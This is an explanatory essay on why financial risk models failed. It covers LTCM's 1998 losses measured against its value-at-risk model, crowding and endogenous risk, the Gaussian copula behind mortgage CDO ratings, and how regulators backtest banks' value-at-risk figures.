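Multiplying by 2.33 again gives a value at risk of $480 million for a month and about $1.66 billion for a year. The yearly standard deviation of $714 million is about 14 percent of the fund's $5 billion in capital, close to the 14.5 percent that MacKenzie reports from LTCM's own risk model.

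In August 1998 LTCM lost more than $1.7 billion, or 8.3 monthly standard deviations. The model had put the chance of losing that much in a whole year at less than 1%. If returns were normally distributed, a month that bad would occur about once in 1.6 quadrillion years, which is over 100,000 times the age of the universe. (Rahl's figure of 80 trillion years treats the monthly loss as a daily one.) On August 21 alone the fund lost $550 million, or 12.2 daily standard deviations.

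When an event that improbable under a model happens, the model is almost certainly wrong. The partners could have suspected this earlier, when the fund lost $310 million in May and $450 million in June. Each loss was within the model's limits, but two such bad months in a row had a probability of only about one in 1,000 under the model.

LTCM had told its investors to expect a yearly standard deviation of 20 percent, well above the model's figure. Even at 20 percent, a loss of 44 percent in one month is 7.6 standard deviations, so the safety margin made no practical difference.

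### From the Russian default to the rescue

The selling began before Russia's default. Salomon Brothers still had a U.S. group that made trades like LTCM's, and by June 1998 it had lost about $200 million for the year. Salomon's new owner, the Travelers Corporation, closed the group in July and sold its positions quickly. The sales moved prices against everyone who held similar positions, including LTCM.

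On August 17 Russia defaulted on its ruble debt and devalued the ruble. The default surprised traders, who had expected the government to print the rubles it owed. At first it seemed to matter little outside Russia, and US stocks rose that day.

LTCM had little money in Russia, but other firms had a great deal. Credit Suisse lost about $1.3 billion, another hedge fund went bankrupt, and rumors spread that the investment bank Lehman Brothers would be next. Firms sold other holdings to cover their Russian losses, and investors moved into the safest and most easily sold assets, known as a flight to quality. In most of its pairs, LTCM owned the riskier or less easily sold asset and had sold the safer one short, so the price gaps in many of its pairs widened at the same time.

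On September 2 Meriwether faxed investors an estimate of the August loss and invited them to add money, arguing that the price gaps were now so wide that the trades looked better than ever. Merton recalled that the letter was on the internet five minutes later. The fund still had about $2.3 billion, but other traders now expected it to fail. That day the price of hurricane bonds, which insurers use to pass on storm risk, fell by 20 percent. Hurricanes had not become more likely, but traders knew that LTCM owned some of the bonds.

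LTCM's trading partners also had a reason to make its losses look larger. Whenever prices moved, the losing side of a contract had to hand over collateral, such as government bonds, to cover its loss so far. Hardly anyone was trading, so the current price was a matter of judgment. A bank that expected LTCM to go bankrupt wanted to collect as much as possible beforehand, so it chose prices that were bad for LTCM. One banker later admitted that his bank had done this and said everybody did. According to MacKenzie, unfavorable prices on stock options cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses.

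The fund's capital had shrunk to about $600 million by the time officials from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York met with the partners on September 20. William McDonough, the president of the New York Fed, later said he stepped in because a default would have made LTCM's trading partners rush to close out hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts at once. Some markets, he said, might have stopped working for a day or longer. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, said this "could have potentially impaired the economies of many nations, including our own".

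McDonough brought LTCM's largest trading partners together, and 14 institutions put in about $3.6 billion of their own money in return for 90 percent of the fund. The Federal Reserve contributed none. The original investors and partners kept $400 million, about a tenth of what they had recently owned. The Federal Reserve's emergency interest rate cut on October 15 helped calm the markets. The new owners finished selling the portfolio in December 1999.

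### Leverage, calm data and correlation

Official inquiries focused on leverage. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) identified how to constrain it as the main policy question. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that weak credit checks by banks and brokers had allowed the fund to become too large and too indebted. MacKenzie accepts that LTCM would have survived with less debt, but he thinks this explains only why the fund was vulnerable, not why so many unrelated trades lost money together.

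Jorion partly blamed the fund's reliance on short-term history. Many of LTCM's models used only about three years of data. Rahl, again drawing on Jorion, reports that other recent periods would have given a daily standard deviation of $200 million instead of $45 million. The losses look far less surprising when measured against the larger figure.

| | $45 million a day | $200 million a day |
|---|---|---|
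| Monthly standard deviation | $206 million | $917 million |
| August loss, in standard deviations | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Expected frequency of such a month | Once in 1.6 quadrillion years | Once in about 3 years |
| August 21 loss, in standard deviations | 12.2 | 2.75 |
| Expected frequency of such a day | Practically never | Once in about 16 months |

If the partners had used the higher figure, they would have had to sell more than three quarters of the portfolio to reduce its risk to $45 million a day. This comparison relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1997 could know which period the next year would resemble. Even a somewhat longer record would have been inadequate for some trades. A McGraw Hill textbook case study describes one gap, between ten-year swap rates and government bond yields, that reached four to five times its level of the previous six years.

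Another explanation for the collapse is that correlations between LTCM's trades rose. The trades, which ranged from Italian government bonds to the shares of merging companies, had little in common economically. In five years of data, the correlations between them were typically 0.1 or less, and the partners assumed about 0.3 to be safe. During the crisis, the correlations jumped to around 0.7, an example of tail dependence.

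A simplified portfolio shows how much this matters. Suppose a fund has N positions of equal size, each with a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between every pair is ρ. The standard deviation of the whole portfolio is then:

s × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

LTCM had 13 major positions in August 1998. For that number, the formula gives a portfolio risk of 5.3s at a correlation of 0.1, 7.7s at 0.3 and 11.1s at 0.7. Going from the assumed correlation of 0.3 to the actual 0.7 therefore raises the risk by 43 percent. Measured against this higher risk, the August loss falls from 8.3 standard deviations to 5.8, which under a normal curve still happens only once in about 25 million years. Even if all 13 positions had moved in perfect step, the loss would have been 4.9 standard deviations. Higher correlations made the loss much worse, but the individual positions must also have moved much further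 than the model allowed.

### Crowded trades

MacKenzie's explanation, that LTCM's success attracted imitators, accounts for both the larger moves and the higher correlations. In January 1998 a new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors who had wanted to invest in LTCM but could not. Costas Kaplanis, who ran this kind of trading worldwide at Salomon in 1998, told MacKenzie that many of LTCM's positions had become "consensus trades" by that summer. Although no competitor had the same portfolio as LTCM, together they held much of it.

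This made unrelated trades fall together. A firm that lost money in Russia might sell its Italian bonds, causing losses at a second firm, which would then sell its British swaps. Kaplanis described a large British bank whose managers, unused to this kind of trading, disliked the daily swings in its swap positions and ordered the traders to sell. The sales hurt both Salomon and LTCM.

To test this account, MacKenzie looked for trades where crowding and a flight to quality should have had different effects. A flight to quality by frightened investors should widen the gap between swap rates and government bond yields in every country. In the United States and Britain, LTCM had bet that this gap would shrink, so forced selling by LTCM and its imitators would widen it further. In France, LTCM had made the opposite bet, so forced selling would hold the gap down. In Japan, its bets offset each other.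 The table gives the average gaps in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Country | LTCM's bet | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Gap shrinks | 52 | 92 | +40 |
| United States | Gap shrinks | 41 | 64 | +23 |
| Japan | Neutral | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| France | Gap widens | 17 | 23 | +6 |

Option prices showed a similar pattern. LTCM had sold options on five major stock indexes in America and Europe but not on Japan's. Option prices imply how much traders expect an index to swing, and this measure rose by 7 to 10 percentage points for the five indexes and by 4.7 points for the Japanese one. MacKenzie found usable data for nine of LTCM's 13 major positions, and all nine fit his explanation.

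The price evidence for crowding by imitators has two weaknesses. The prices came from JWM Partners, the fund that Meriwether ran after LTCM, and crowding reflects better on LTCM's partners than recklessness does. MacKenzie also acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if traders had marked down whatever they thought LTCM owned, so the price data cannot separate the effect of many imitators from that of one very large fund in trouble. Salomon's sales in July are better evidence of imitation because they hurt other funds before anyone expected LTCM to fail.

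MacKenzie compares 1998 with September 2001, when investors also rushed into safe assets after the September 11 attacks. JWM Partners, which held smaller versions of similar trades, roughly broke even that month. MacKenzie's interviewees guessed that the industry then had perhaps a tenth as much capital in such trades as in 1998. But JWM also had less leverage than LTCM, and the shocks were different, so the comparison is only modest evidence that the amount of capital in these trades mattered in 1998.

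LTCM's size would have been dangerous even if no other funds had imitated it. Tepper and Borowiecki (2014) estimated that a forced sale of its portfolio threatened to destabilize the markets for bank funding and for bets on stock-market swings. A standard value-at-risk calculation assumes that a fund can sell at roughly the current price. LTCM held so much that its own sales would have changed the price, and after August it could neither shrink its positions quickly nor find new investors.

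Value at risk may have added to the selling. Many banks set a value-at-risk limit for each group of traders. When prices swung more, the measured risk rose, and a group that hit its limit had to sell. Jorion disputed the broader claim that such systems destabilize markets. In a 2002 paper, he studied the capital that regulators required commercial banks to hold based on their value at risk, and concluded that these requirements were not to blame for the turmoil of 1998, as *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002) reported. This does not settle whether the banks' internal limits forced traders to sell. One of the traders MacKenzie interviewed said that they did.

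### Endogenous risk

Crowded trades are an example of endogenous risk, which comes from the reactions of people and institutions inside a system, including their use of the same models. In *Endogenous Risk*, the economist Jon Danielsson (2025) compares it to poker, where players react to each other, rather than roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel.

His main illustration is the Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge that began to wobble violently soon after it opened in June 2000. People's steps push a bridge slightly from side to side. If a thousand people walk independently, these pushes almost cancel, and the chance that everyone falls into step by accident is practically zero. But when the bridge moved a little, people adjusted their stance to keep their balance. This made them push in the same direction at the same time, so the bridge moved more. That feedback made it almost certain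 that people would fall into step.

Danielsson shows how the same thing happens with prices. A bank owns 100 securities worth $10 each, funded by $200 of its own capital and $800 of debt. It must keep its leverage at 5 to 1. If the price falls to $9, its assets are worth $900, its capital falls to $100 and its leverage rises to 9 to 1. To get back to 5 to 1, the bank must sell $400 of securities and repay that much debt. If the bank is too small for its sales to affect the price, it ends with $500 of assets and still has $100 of capital.

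If each security sold lowers the price by 0.1 percent, the bank's sales reduce the value of what it still owns, so it has to sell more. In Danielsson's example, the price settles at $8.49. The last two rows of the table extend his calculation to two and three identical banks that follow the same rule.

| Sellers | Final price | Capital left at each bank |
|---|---|---|
| One bank too small to affect the price | $9.00 | $100 |
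| One large bank | $8.49 | $73 |
| Two large banks | $7.72 | $40 |
| Three large banks | $6.76 | $14 |

A risk model that treats the price as given is exactly right for the small bank. If three large banks used the same model with the same data, each would lose almost all its capital in a price fall for which the model predicted a loss of half.

Crowding can also make the data misleading before anything goes wrong. While imitators were still buying into LTCM's trades, their purchases probably helped the price gaps close sooner, giving LTCM quick and steady profits. LTCM's risk model used prices from those years, so the calm in its data was partly a result of the crowding that later made the selling so violent. Danielsson describes this as perceived risk falling while actual risk builds up.

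People at LTCM understood the mechanism. LTCM employee Gérard Gennotte had co-written a study of the stock market crash of October 19, 1987, when prices fell by about 23 percent. Many investors had followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell stocks as prices dropped. The strategy covered only about 3 percent of the market's value. But in the three trading days before the crash it called for sales of $12 billion, and investors managed to sell only $4 billion, which left a large backlog on the day of the crash. Yet LTCM's risk model contained no equation for how other traders would react to losses.

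### The partners' defense

The partners have a reasonable case that they were not reckless. On the day his Nobel prize was announced, Merton warned his students that measuring a risk does not eliminate it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Risk without Reward* (2001). Until 1998 the fund's returns had varied less than its model predicted, with a yearly standard deviation of 11 percent. The partners also raised the model's risk estimates above what the data showed and required investors to keep their money in the fund for at least three years.

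LTCM also ran stress tests, which estimate the losses from a specific disaster regardless of how likely it is. It tested a stock market crash, a default by Italy, a devaluation by China and the failure of Europe's planned single currency. It bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default and set aside money in case lenders suddenly demanded more collateral. Feridun (2005), in *Value at Risk*, concluded that LTCM had relied too much on value at risk and too little on stress tests, but a mistaken assumption about other traders was probably a bigger problem than too few tests. Rosenfeld, one of the partners, told MacKenzie that they had expected other traders to buy whenever the gaps became unusually wide, which would limit further widening, but in August 1998 those traders were selling.

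Many of LTCM's trades eventually worked. Royal Dutch and Shell shared the income of a single oil business in a fixed ratio. In 1997, Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 percent more than that ratio justified, and LTCM bet that the premium would disappear. The premium rose above 17 percent at times during the crisis and disappeared in the spring of 2001. LTCM had been right about the shares, but anyone making this bet with borrowed money needed enough capital to hold it until then.

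Danielsson's objection is stronger for LTCM's largest trade of 1998, a bet that stock prices would swing less than option prices implied. The bet later paid off for the institutions that had taken over the fund. But in his view, the options had become expensive because traders feared what would happen to LTCM, and option prices could return to normal only after the fund had failed. If so, the partners could not have made that profit by holding out longer.

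Meriwether told MacKenzie that the world had changed and the partners had not recognized it. According to Rahl, Rosenfeld conceded in a 2009 talk at MIT that if LTCM had survived 1998, it would have collapsed far more spectacularly in 2007 and 2008.

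## Mortgage securities and the Gaussian copula

LTCM's partners had underestimated how far seemingly unrelated trades could fall together. In the years before 2007, investors in American mortgages similarly relied on an estimate of how many homeowners would default at the same time.

A bank that makes a home loan can keep it and collect the payments, or sell it. To sell thousands at once, the bank transfers them to a separate legal entity, which issues bonds and pays the bondholders from the homeowners' monthly payments. These bonds are mortgage-backed securities. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) works the same way, but it usually pools company debts or other securities instead of home loans. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade all these bonds from AAA, the safest, through BBB, which is still "investment grade", down to junk.

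### How slicing turns risky loans into AAA bonds

The issuer usually cuts the bonds into slices, or tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, describe a typical division. The bottom slice covers 5 percent of the pool and takes the first losses. The middle slice covers the next 15 percent, and the top slice covers the remaining 80 percent and loses nothing until the pool's losses exceed 20 percent. A pool that deserves a BBB rating as a whole can therefore have a top slice rated AAA. Issuers made that slice as large as the rating agencies would allow, so it might only just qualify for AAA.

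Suppose a pool has 100 equal mortgages, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and a default wipes out the whole loan. If defaults are independent, the chance that more than 20 borrowers default is about one in 48 million. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance of a housing slump, and each borrower has a 32 percent chance of default in a slump and a 2 percent chance otherwise. Each borrower's overall chance of default is still 5 percent, but in a slump about 32 borrowers default.

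| Slice | First default that causes a loss | Chance of a loss, unrelated borrowers | Chance of a loss, shared slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 5% | 1st | 99% | 88% |
| Middle 15% | 6th | 38% | 11% |
| Top 80% | 21st | 1 in 48 million | 1 in 10 |

The shared slump makes the top slice millions of times more dangerous, but it makes the lower slices safer because pools with very few defaults also become more common. An investor who knew only the average default rate could not tell these two pools apart.

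The effect of correlation on the middle slice is harder to predict. Donnelly and Embrechts calculated expected losses for a pool of 125 bonds in which each of three slices absorbed three defaults. As the correlation between defaults rose, the expected loss always fell for the bottom slice and rose for the third. The middle slice's expected loss rose when each bond had a 1 percent chance of default and fell when each had a 4 percent chance. An analyst with the wrong correlation might not know whether the error made the middle slice look too safe or too risky.

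### Li's model of default times

The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek developed an early model of joint defaults between 1987 and 1991, and the bank J.P. Morgan released a similar one, CreditMetrics, in 1997. Both calculated only whether borrowers would default within a single period, not when. David Li, a bank analyst with actuarial training, included the timing by treating a borrower's default like a death. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces his idea to actuaries who priced pensions for married couples. When one spouse dies, the other becomes more likely to die soon, which the actuaries called "broken heart" syndrome. Allowing for it lowered the value of a joint pension by about 5 percent.

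*On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) first models the time until default for each borrower separately. In the simplest case, the default rate h is constant, and the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−ht). If h is 0.1 per year, a borrower has a 9.5 percent chance of defaulting in the first year and lasts ten years on average. Li preferred to estimate these chances from the market prices of a company's bonds because rating agencies reacted slowly to bad news.

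The separate chances do not determine how defaults combine. Li joined them with a copula, a function that turns separate probability distributions into one joint distribution and so fixes how they depend on each other. If F₁(t₁) is the chance that the first borrower defaults by time t₁, and so on, the Gaussian copula gives the chance that all n borrowers default by their respective times as:

Φₙ(Φ⁻¹(F₁(t₁)), …, Φ⁻¹(Fₙ(tₙ)))

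Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, and Φₙ is the joint distribution of n correlated normal variables.

A simulation does the same thing in steps. The computer draws one number for each borrower from a standard normal curve, with a chosen correlation between the draws. It converts each number into a percentile and then into the default time at that percentile. A draw of −1 is at the 16th percentile, so a borrower with h at 0.1 defaults after 1.7 years. A draw of 0 gives 6.9 years, and a draw of 1 gives 18.4 years. Because the draws are correlated, low draws tend to occur together, and so do early defaults. After many thousands of runs, the analyst counts how often losses reached each slice.

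Li valued a contract that paid $1 if any of five companies defaulted within two years. With a hazard rate h of 0.1 for each company, the contract was worth 58 cents if defaults were independent and 16 cents if the companies always defaulted together.

Li's general model allowed a different correlation for every pair of borrowers. A pool of 100 loans has 4,950 pairs, however, and analysts commonly used a single number, ρ, for all of them, as Li had in this example. Borrower i's draw is then:

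Yᵢ = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

Z is a normal variable common to all borrowers, which analysts interpreted as the state of the economy, and εᵢ represents the individual borrower's luck. This version was fast and easy to calibrate.

All of Li's examples involved company debt, not mortgages. He wrote that the problem of finding a joint distribution "has no unique solution", and he listed other copulas. Choosing the Gaussian copula was therefore a structural assumption. It was convenient, and Li showed that CreditMetrics already used it without naming it.

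### Tail dependence

The Gaussian copula's best-known flaw concerns extreme events. The coefficient of tail dependence, λ, measures how often two variables are extreme together:

λ = the limit, as q approaches 1, of P(Y is above its q-quantile, given that X is above its q-quantile)

With q at 0.99, this is the chance that Y has a one-in-a-hundred event, given that X has one. With q at 0.999, the events are one in a thousand, and so on. If λ is zero, the variables become practically independent at the extremes. The definition uses unusually high values, but the result is the same for unusually early defaults because the normal curve is symmetric.

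For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero at any correlation below 1. Suppose X and Y are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and X takes a high value, x. Then Y follows a normal curve centered on ρx, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To reach x as well, Y must exceed its center by (1 − ρ)x. Measured in standard deviations, that distance is:

x × √((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))

At a correlation of 0.5, this distance is 0.58x. The chance that Y also exceeds x is 12 percent when x is 2, about 1 percent when x is 4 and 0.03 percent when x is 6. λ is the limit of twice this chance, since either variable could be the one at the threshold. The distance grows without bound as x rises, so the limit is zero, and a higher correlation below 1 only slows the decline.

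The Student t copula behaves differently. A computer can simulate it by drawing correlated normal numbers and then dividing all of them by the same random number. When that number happens to be close to zero, every result becomes extreme at once. A setting called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how often this happens, and lower values make it more common. The coefficient is:

λ = 2 × t(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)))

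where t gives the probability that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom falls below the value in brackets. With ρ at 0.5 and ν at 4, that value is −1.29, the probability is 0.127 and λ is about 0.25.

The table compares the copulas for two loans. The middle columns give the chance that the second loan has an event this rare if the first one does.

| Model | Both have a 1-in-100 event | Second, given first (1 in 100) | Second, given first (1 in 1,000) | Limit (λ) |
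|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 1 in 770 | 13% | 5% | 0 |
| Student t, correlation 0.5, ν = 4 | 1 in 350 | 29% | 26% | 25% |

The Gaussian copula allows for joint disasters but makes them less likely than the t and Gumbel copulas do at the same correlation. Under the Gaussian, two one-in-a-hundred events happen together about 1.3 times in 1,000, which is 13 times as often as if they were independent. The t copula with the same correlation more than doubles that figure, and the gap widens as the events get rarer. Donnelly and Embrechts found a similar pattern when they drew 5,000 points each from a Gaussian and a Gumbel copula, both with a correlation of about 0.7. Both variables exceeded two standard deviations 43 times under the Gaussian and 70 times under the Gumbel. They both exceeded three standard deviations once under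 the Gaussian and five times under the Gumbel.

### CDOs made from mortgage slices

The middle slices of mortgage pools, rated BBB, were hard to sell because they were too risky for cautious investors and paid too little for bold ones. Banks therefore bought many of them, pooled them in a CDO and cut that pool into new slices, most of which received AAA ratings. Donnelly and Embrechts estimate that a CDO built from 150 slices, each with its own pool of 150 bonds, depended on 22,500 underlying bonds. An investor would have had to read about 22,500 pages to get through the contracts for the slices.

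The second round of slicing added much less safety than the ratings implied. Pooling many mortgages had already averaged out the bad luck of individual borrowers, so the main risk left in the middle slices was one they all shared. In the earlier example, a slump causes about 32 defaults in each pool of 100 mortgages, enough to wipe out the middle slice. A national slump would do this to nearly every pool at once, and a CDO made of middle slices would lose almost everything, including its AAA part.

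The agencies' procedures hid this problem. In *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, a companion to their history of the formula, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) describe how one group at each agency rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. The CDO group took the first group's ratings as given and fed them into much the same Gaussian model that it used for company debt. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), the same as for two companies in one industry. The agencies had very little data on how mortgage securities failed together, so they based these numbers mostly on judgment.

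The default rates were also unreliable. Subprime securities dated only from the 1990s, and since then house prices had risen almost continuously and there had been only one, fairly mild recession. Lending had also changed. Insurance Journal (2008) reported the view of David Ingram, a reinsurance executive, that mortgage models had missed both the effect of different down payments and lenders' move from the best subprime borrowers to riskier ones.

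Issuers could download the agencies' models, and they took advantage of them. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used programs to search for the highest-yielding pool that would still earn a large AAA slice. High yields usually meant high risk, so the programs tended to select securities whose risks the models didn't capture. CDOs also displaced the traditional buyers of middle slices, who had examined the underlying mortgages very carefully. This was another case of endogenous risk, because reliance on the models helped to create the correlated defaults to which the models assigned a very low probability.

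### What the AAA ratings were worth

Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) cites Standard & Poor's own figures for both the forecast and the outcome. The agency had put the chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12 percent, but about 28 percent defaulted, more than two hundred times the forecast rate. Since most of the CDOs that failed depended on the same housing market, their defaults are closer to one failed forecast than to hundreds of separate ones. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, though a downgrade is not a default.

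MacKenzie and Spears cite losses on mortgage-based CDOs of $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS. AIG had sold what amounted to insurance on the safest slices, which ranked above even the AAA ones. In August 2007 the head of the unit responsible said it was hard to imagine "losing one dollar in any of those transactions". Donnelly and Embrechts report that as late as March 2009 no default on those slices had cost AIG anything. But many of its contracts required it to hand over collateral whenever the insured securities lost market value. The collateral grew from $2.9 billion at the end of 2007 to $32.8 billion nine months later, and on September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. AIG had not modeled the risk of collateral calls at all before 2007, and even a perfect model of defaults would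 not have included it.

### Warnings before 2007

The flaws were already known. In 1992 the economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that banks selling off their loans had shown ignorance of the importance of correlation and of the possibility that prices could fall. The Japanese statistician Masaaki Sibuya had proved in 1960 that extremes become independent under the Gaussian copula. Paul Embrechts and two colleagues pointed out the danger for finance in a 1998 report, and Embrechts repeated it in a talk in New York in March 1999. During the coffee break, Li told him he wanted to apply copulas to CDOs. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann also wrote directly for risk managers in *Pitfalls and alternatives*, published in the trade magazine *Risk*.

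In 2001 Embrechts, Danielsson and five others sent a formal warning to the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. They wrote that statistical models underestimated the risk of assets falling together and that heavy reliance on rating agencies was misguided. According to Donnelly and Embrechts, the committee's reaction was "basically nil".

Market prices also tested the model. Correlation is a property of the loans in a pool, so a single correlation should have reproduced the prices of all the pool's slices. Instead, traders always needed a higher correlation for the top slice than for the middle ones, a pattern they called the correlation skew. The skew was not conclusive evidence against the model, since prices also depend on whether buyers think a return is worth the effort. One interviewee told MacKenzie and Spears that nobody would read a prospectus and hire a lawyer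 to earn an extra 0.03 percent. But most of the specialists they interviewed saw the skew as a sign that the model was flawed.

A more dramatic warning came in May 2005. Many hedge funds had sold insurance on the bottom slice of a standard pool of company debts and bought insurance on the middle slice. They chose the amounts so that a general change in credit quality would cause offsetting gains and losses. On May 5, Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk. Trouble at two companies threatened the bottom slice much more than the middle one. As funds rushed to undo the trade, insurance on the bottom slice became more expensive and insurance on the middle slice became cheaper, so they lost on both sides. On some days, no correlation value could make the model match market prices. The *Wall Street Journal* explained the model's limitations on its front page that September.

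### Why banks kept a model they distrusted

MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 29 "quants", the people who build financial models. The eight interviews that took place before the crisis are especially useful, because people asked later may have wanted to avoid blame. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including three who had helped to develop it, and only the most junior came close to defending it. One called it "an elaborate interpolation", a way of filling in the gaps between known prices, rather than a model.

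The Gaussian copula stayed in use partly because of how banks paid traders. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted the bank to count all the expected profit immediately, because that raised the year's bonus and few traders would stay for ten years. Auditors became stricter after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had counted future profits too freely. They wanted a profit estimate based on observable prices and evidence that the trader had offset the risks. Correlation is not observable, but auditors accepted a figure that traders calculated from market prices with the standard Gaussian model. One quant called the model "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

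Risk controllers used the same model to check whether a trade was safe. One quant described what would happen to someone who invented a much better model. Its recommended hedges would differ from the standard ones, so the bank's controllers would consider the position risky. Other banks would keep pricing with the old model, and the inventor could lose money for years before being proved right. A monthly service added to the pressure to conform by showing each bank how far its valuations were from the average.

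Traders also used the model to communicate. Two CDOs can be hard to compare, but traders could convert each price into an implied correlation and bargain over that number. This worked only if both sides used similar models. J.P. Morgan's quants developed the version that became standard around 2004, but the bank waited a year to adopt it internally, and then did so because everyone else had. Better alternatives appeared later in the decade, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a minor market participant, that had switched. When the standard model repeatedly failed to match prices during the crisis, banks modified it by assuming that lenders recover less from defaults in a bad economy.

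Each of these decisions made sense for the person making it. A trader who was alone in abandoning the model would have lost pay, approval for trades and a common language with other traders, without changing how the rest of the market behaved.

### How much was the formula's fault

Salmon's *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) made Li's formula famous as the one that "killed Wall Street". Donnelly and Embrechts reject this. In a letter that the *Financial Times* did not print, they compared blaming the formula to blaming Einstein's E = mc² for the atomic bomb. They agree that the Gaussian copula was too simple for the job, but they blame the industry for ignoring warnings and barely modeling the housing market. They also admit that academics had not known how enormous the market had become, and they argue that finance needed better mathematics rather than less.

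MacKenzie and Spears also think the headline was wrong, for different reasons. By the time of the crisis, the agencies had only partly moved from the older one-period models to Li's version. The skeptical quants in banks' derivatives departments, who used the most advanced versions, lost amounts of around a billion dollars. Sinking a global bank took losses of $20 billion to $50 billion, and losses of that size came from mortgage-based CDOs. Other departments often handled these and left most of the analysis to the agencies. A senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs stared blankly when MacKenzie asked which correlation model the firm used.

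Vasicek's formula makes it possible to compare some of these explanations. In a very large pool where each security has a probability p of default, the chance that more than a share x of them default is:

1 − Φ((√(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) / √ρ)

Suppose a CDO holds BBB mortgage securities, each with a 2 percent chance of default over five years, and the correlation is 0.3. If the top slice starts to lose money once 32 percent of the securities have defaulted, its chance of a loss is 0.12 percent, the same as Standard & Poor's estimate for an AAA rating. Each of the other rows changes one assumption. The Student t row comes from a similar calculation.

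| Assumption changed | Chance that the top slice takes a loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| Student t copula with ν = 4 | 1.0% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 10% chance of default for each security | 5.2% |
| 30% chance of default for each security | 40% |

Changing the copula makes a loss about eight times as likely, so the slice would not have been rated AAA. This supports Donnelly and Embrechts, who argue that many investors would have avoided the bonds if they had tested them with another copula. Doubling the correlation has about the same effect. But neither change raises the chance of a loss close to 28 percent, the share of AAA-rated CDOs that defaulted. Reaching that level requires a far higher default rate for the mortgage securities themselves, which supports MacKenzie and Spears's emphasis on data from good years and on the agencies' two-step procedure.

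A better copula also wouldn't have changed the issuers' incentives. They had searched for the riskiest pools that could pass the agencies' models, and they could have done the same with a t copula. The AAA slices would have been smaller, but issuers could still have filled the pools with mortgages riskier than the ratings suggested.

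## Bank loss models in 2007 and 2008 and how they were tested

In August 2007, as investors stopped buying mortgage securities, Goldman Sachs disclosed that its flagship hedge fund had lost 27 percent of its value since the start of the year. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

One commentator took this to mean something that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated the real figure under a normal curve in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*. A loss of five standard deviations should occur on one day in about 13,900 years, and a loss of 25 on one day in about 1.3 × 10^135 years. The odds of the larger loss are similar to those of winning a national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

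Dowd and his co-authors dismissed the defense that real losses have heavy tails, writing that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. But a heavy tail can move it further than that. If a loss twice as large is only eight times rarer, as in the example in the first section, a 25-deviation day comes about once in 340 years, and a bank could meet one through bad luck. Two in a row would still come only about once in 29 million years if the days were independent. A heavy tail can therefore explain Viniar's remark only if extreme days also come in clusters.

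### What a backtest can detect

Banks measured their trading risk with value at risk, the daily loss they expected to exceed on one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called a breach. Since the late 1990s regulators have let large banks calculate value at risk with their own models and have based capital requirements on the result, which gives banks a reason to report a low figure. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, describe the backtest that regulators use to check these figures. A bank starts with a capital requirement of three times its ten-day value at risk. If it has four or fewer breaches in a year, it stays in the green zone and faces no penalty. Five to nine breaches put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is four.

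A correct model should produce about 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days. If the true chance of a breach is p and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k breaches in n days is:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of n. If a bank's limit is too low and the true breach rate is 2 percent, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four breaches are 0.6, 3.3, 8.3, 14.0 and 17.7 percent. These add up to 44 percent, so a model that predicts half the true breach rate has a 44 percent chance of passing the test.

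| True breach rate | Expected breaches in 250 days | Chance of staying in the green zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% |
| 4% | 10 | 3% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A stricter cutoff would also fail more correct models. If regulators allowed only three breaches a year, a model with a 2 percent breach rate would pass 26 percent of the time, but a correct model would fail 24 percent of the time. Four years of results would reduce both errors. If regulators allowed up to 15 breaches over that period, the model with the 2 percent rate would pass about 15 percent of the time and the correct one would fail about 5 percent of the time. By then, however, the bank will have changed its portfolio and probably its model.

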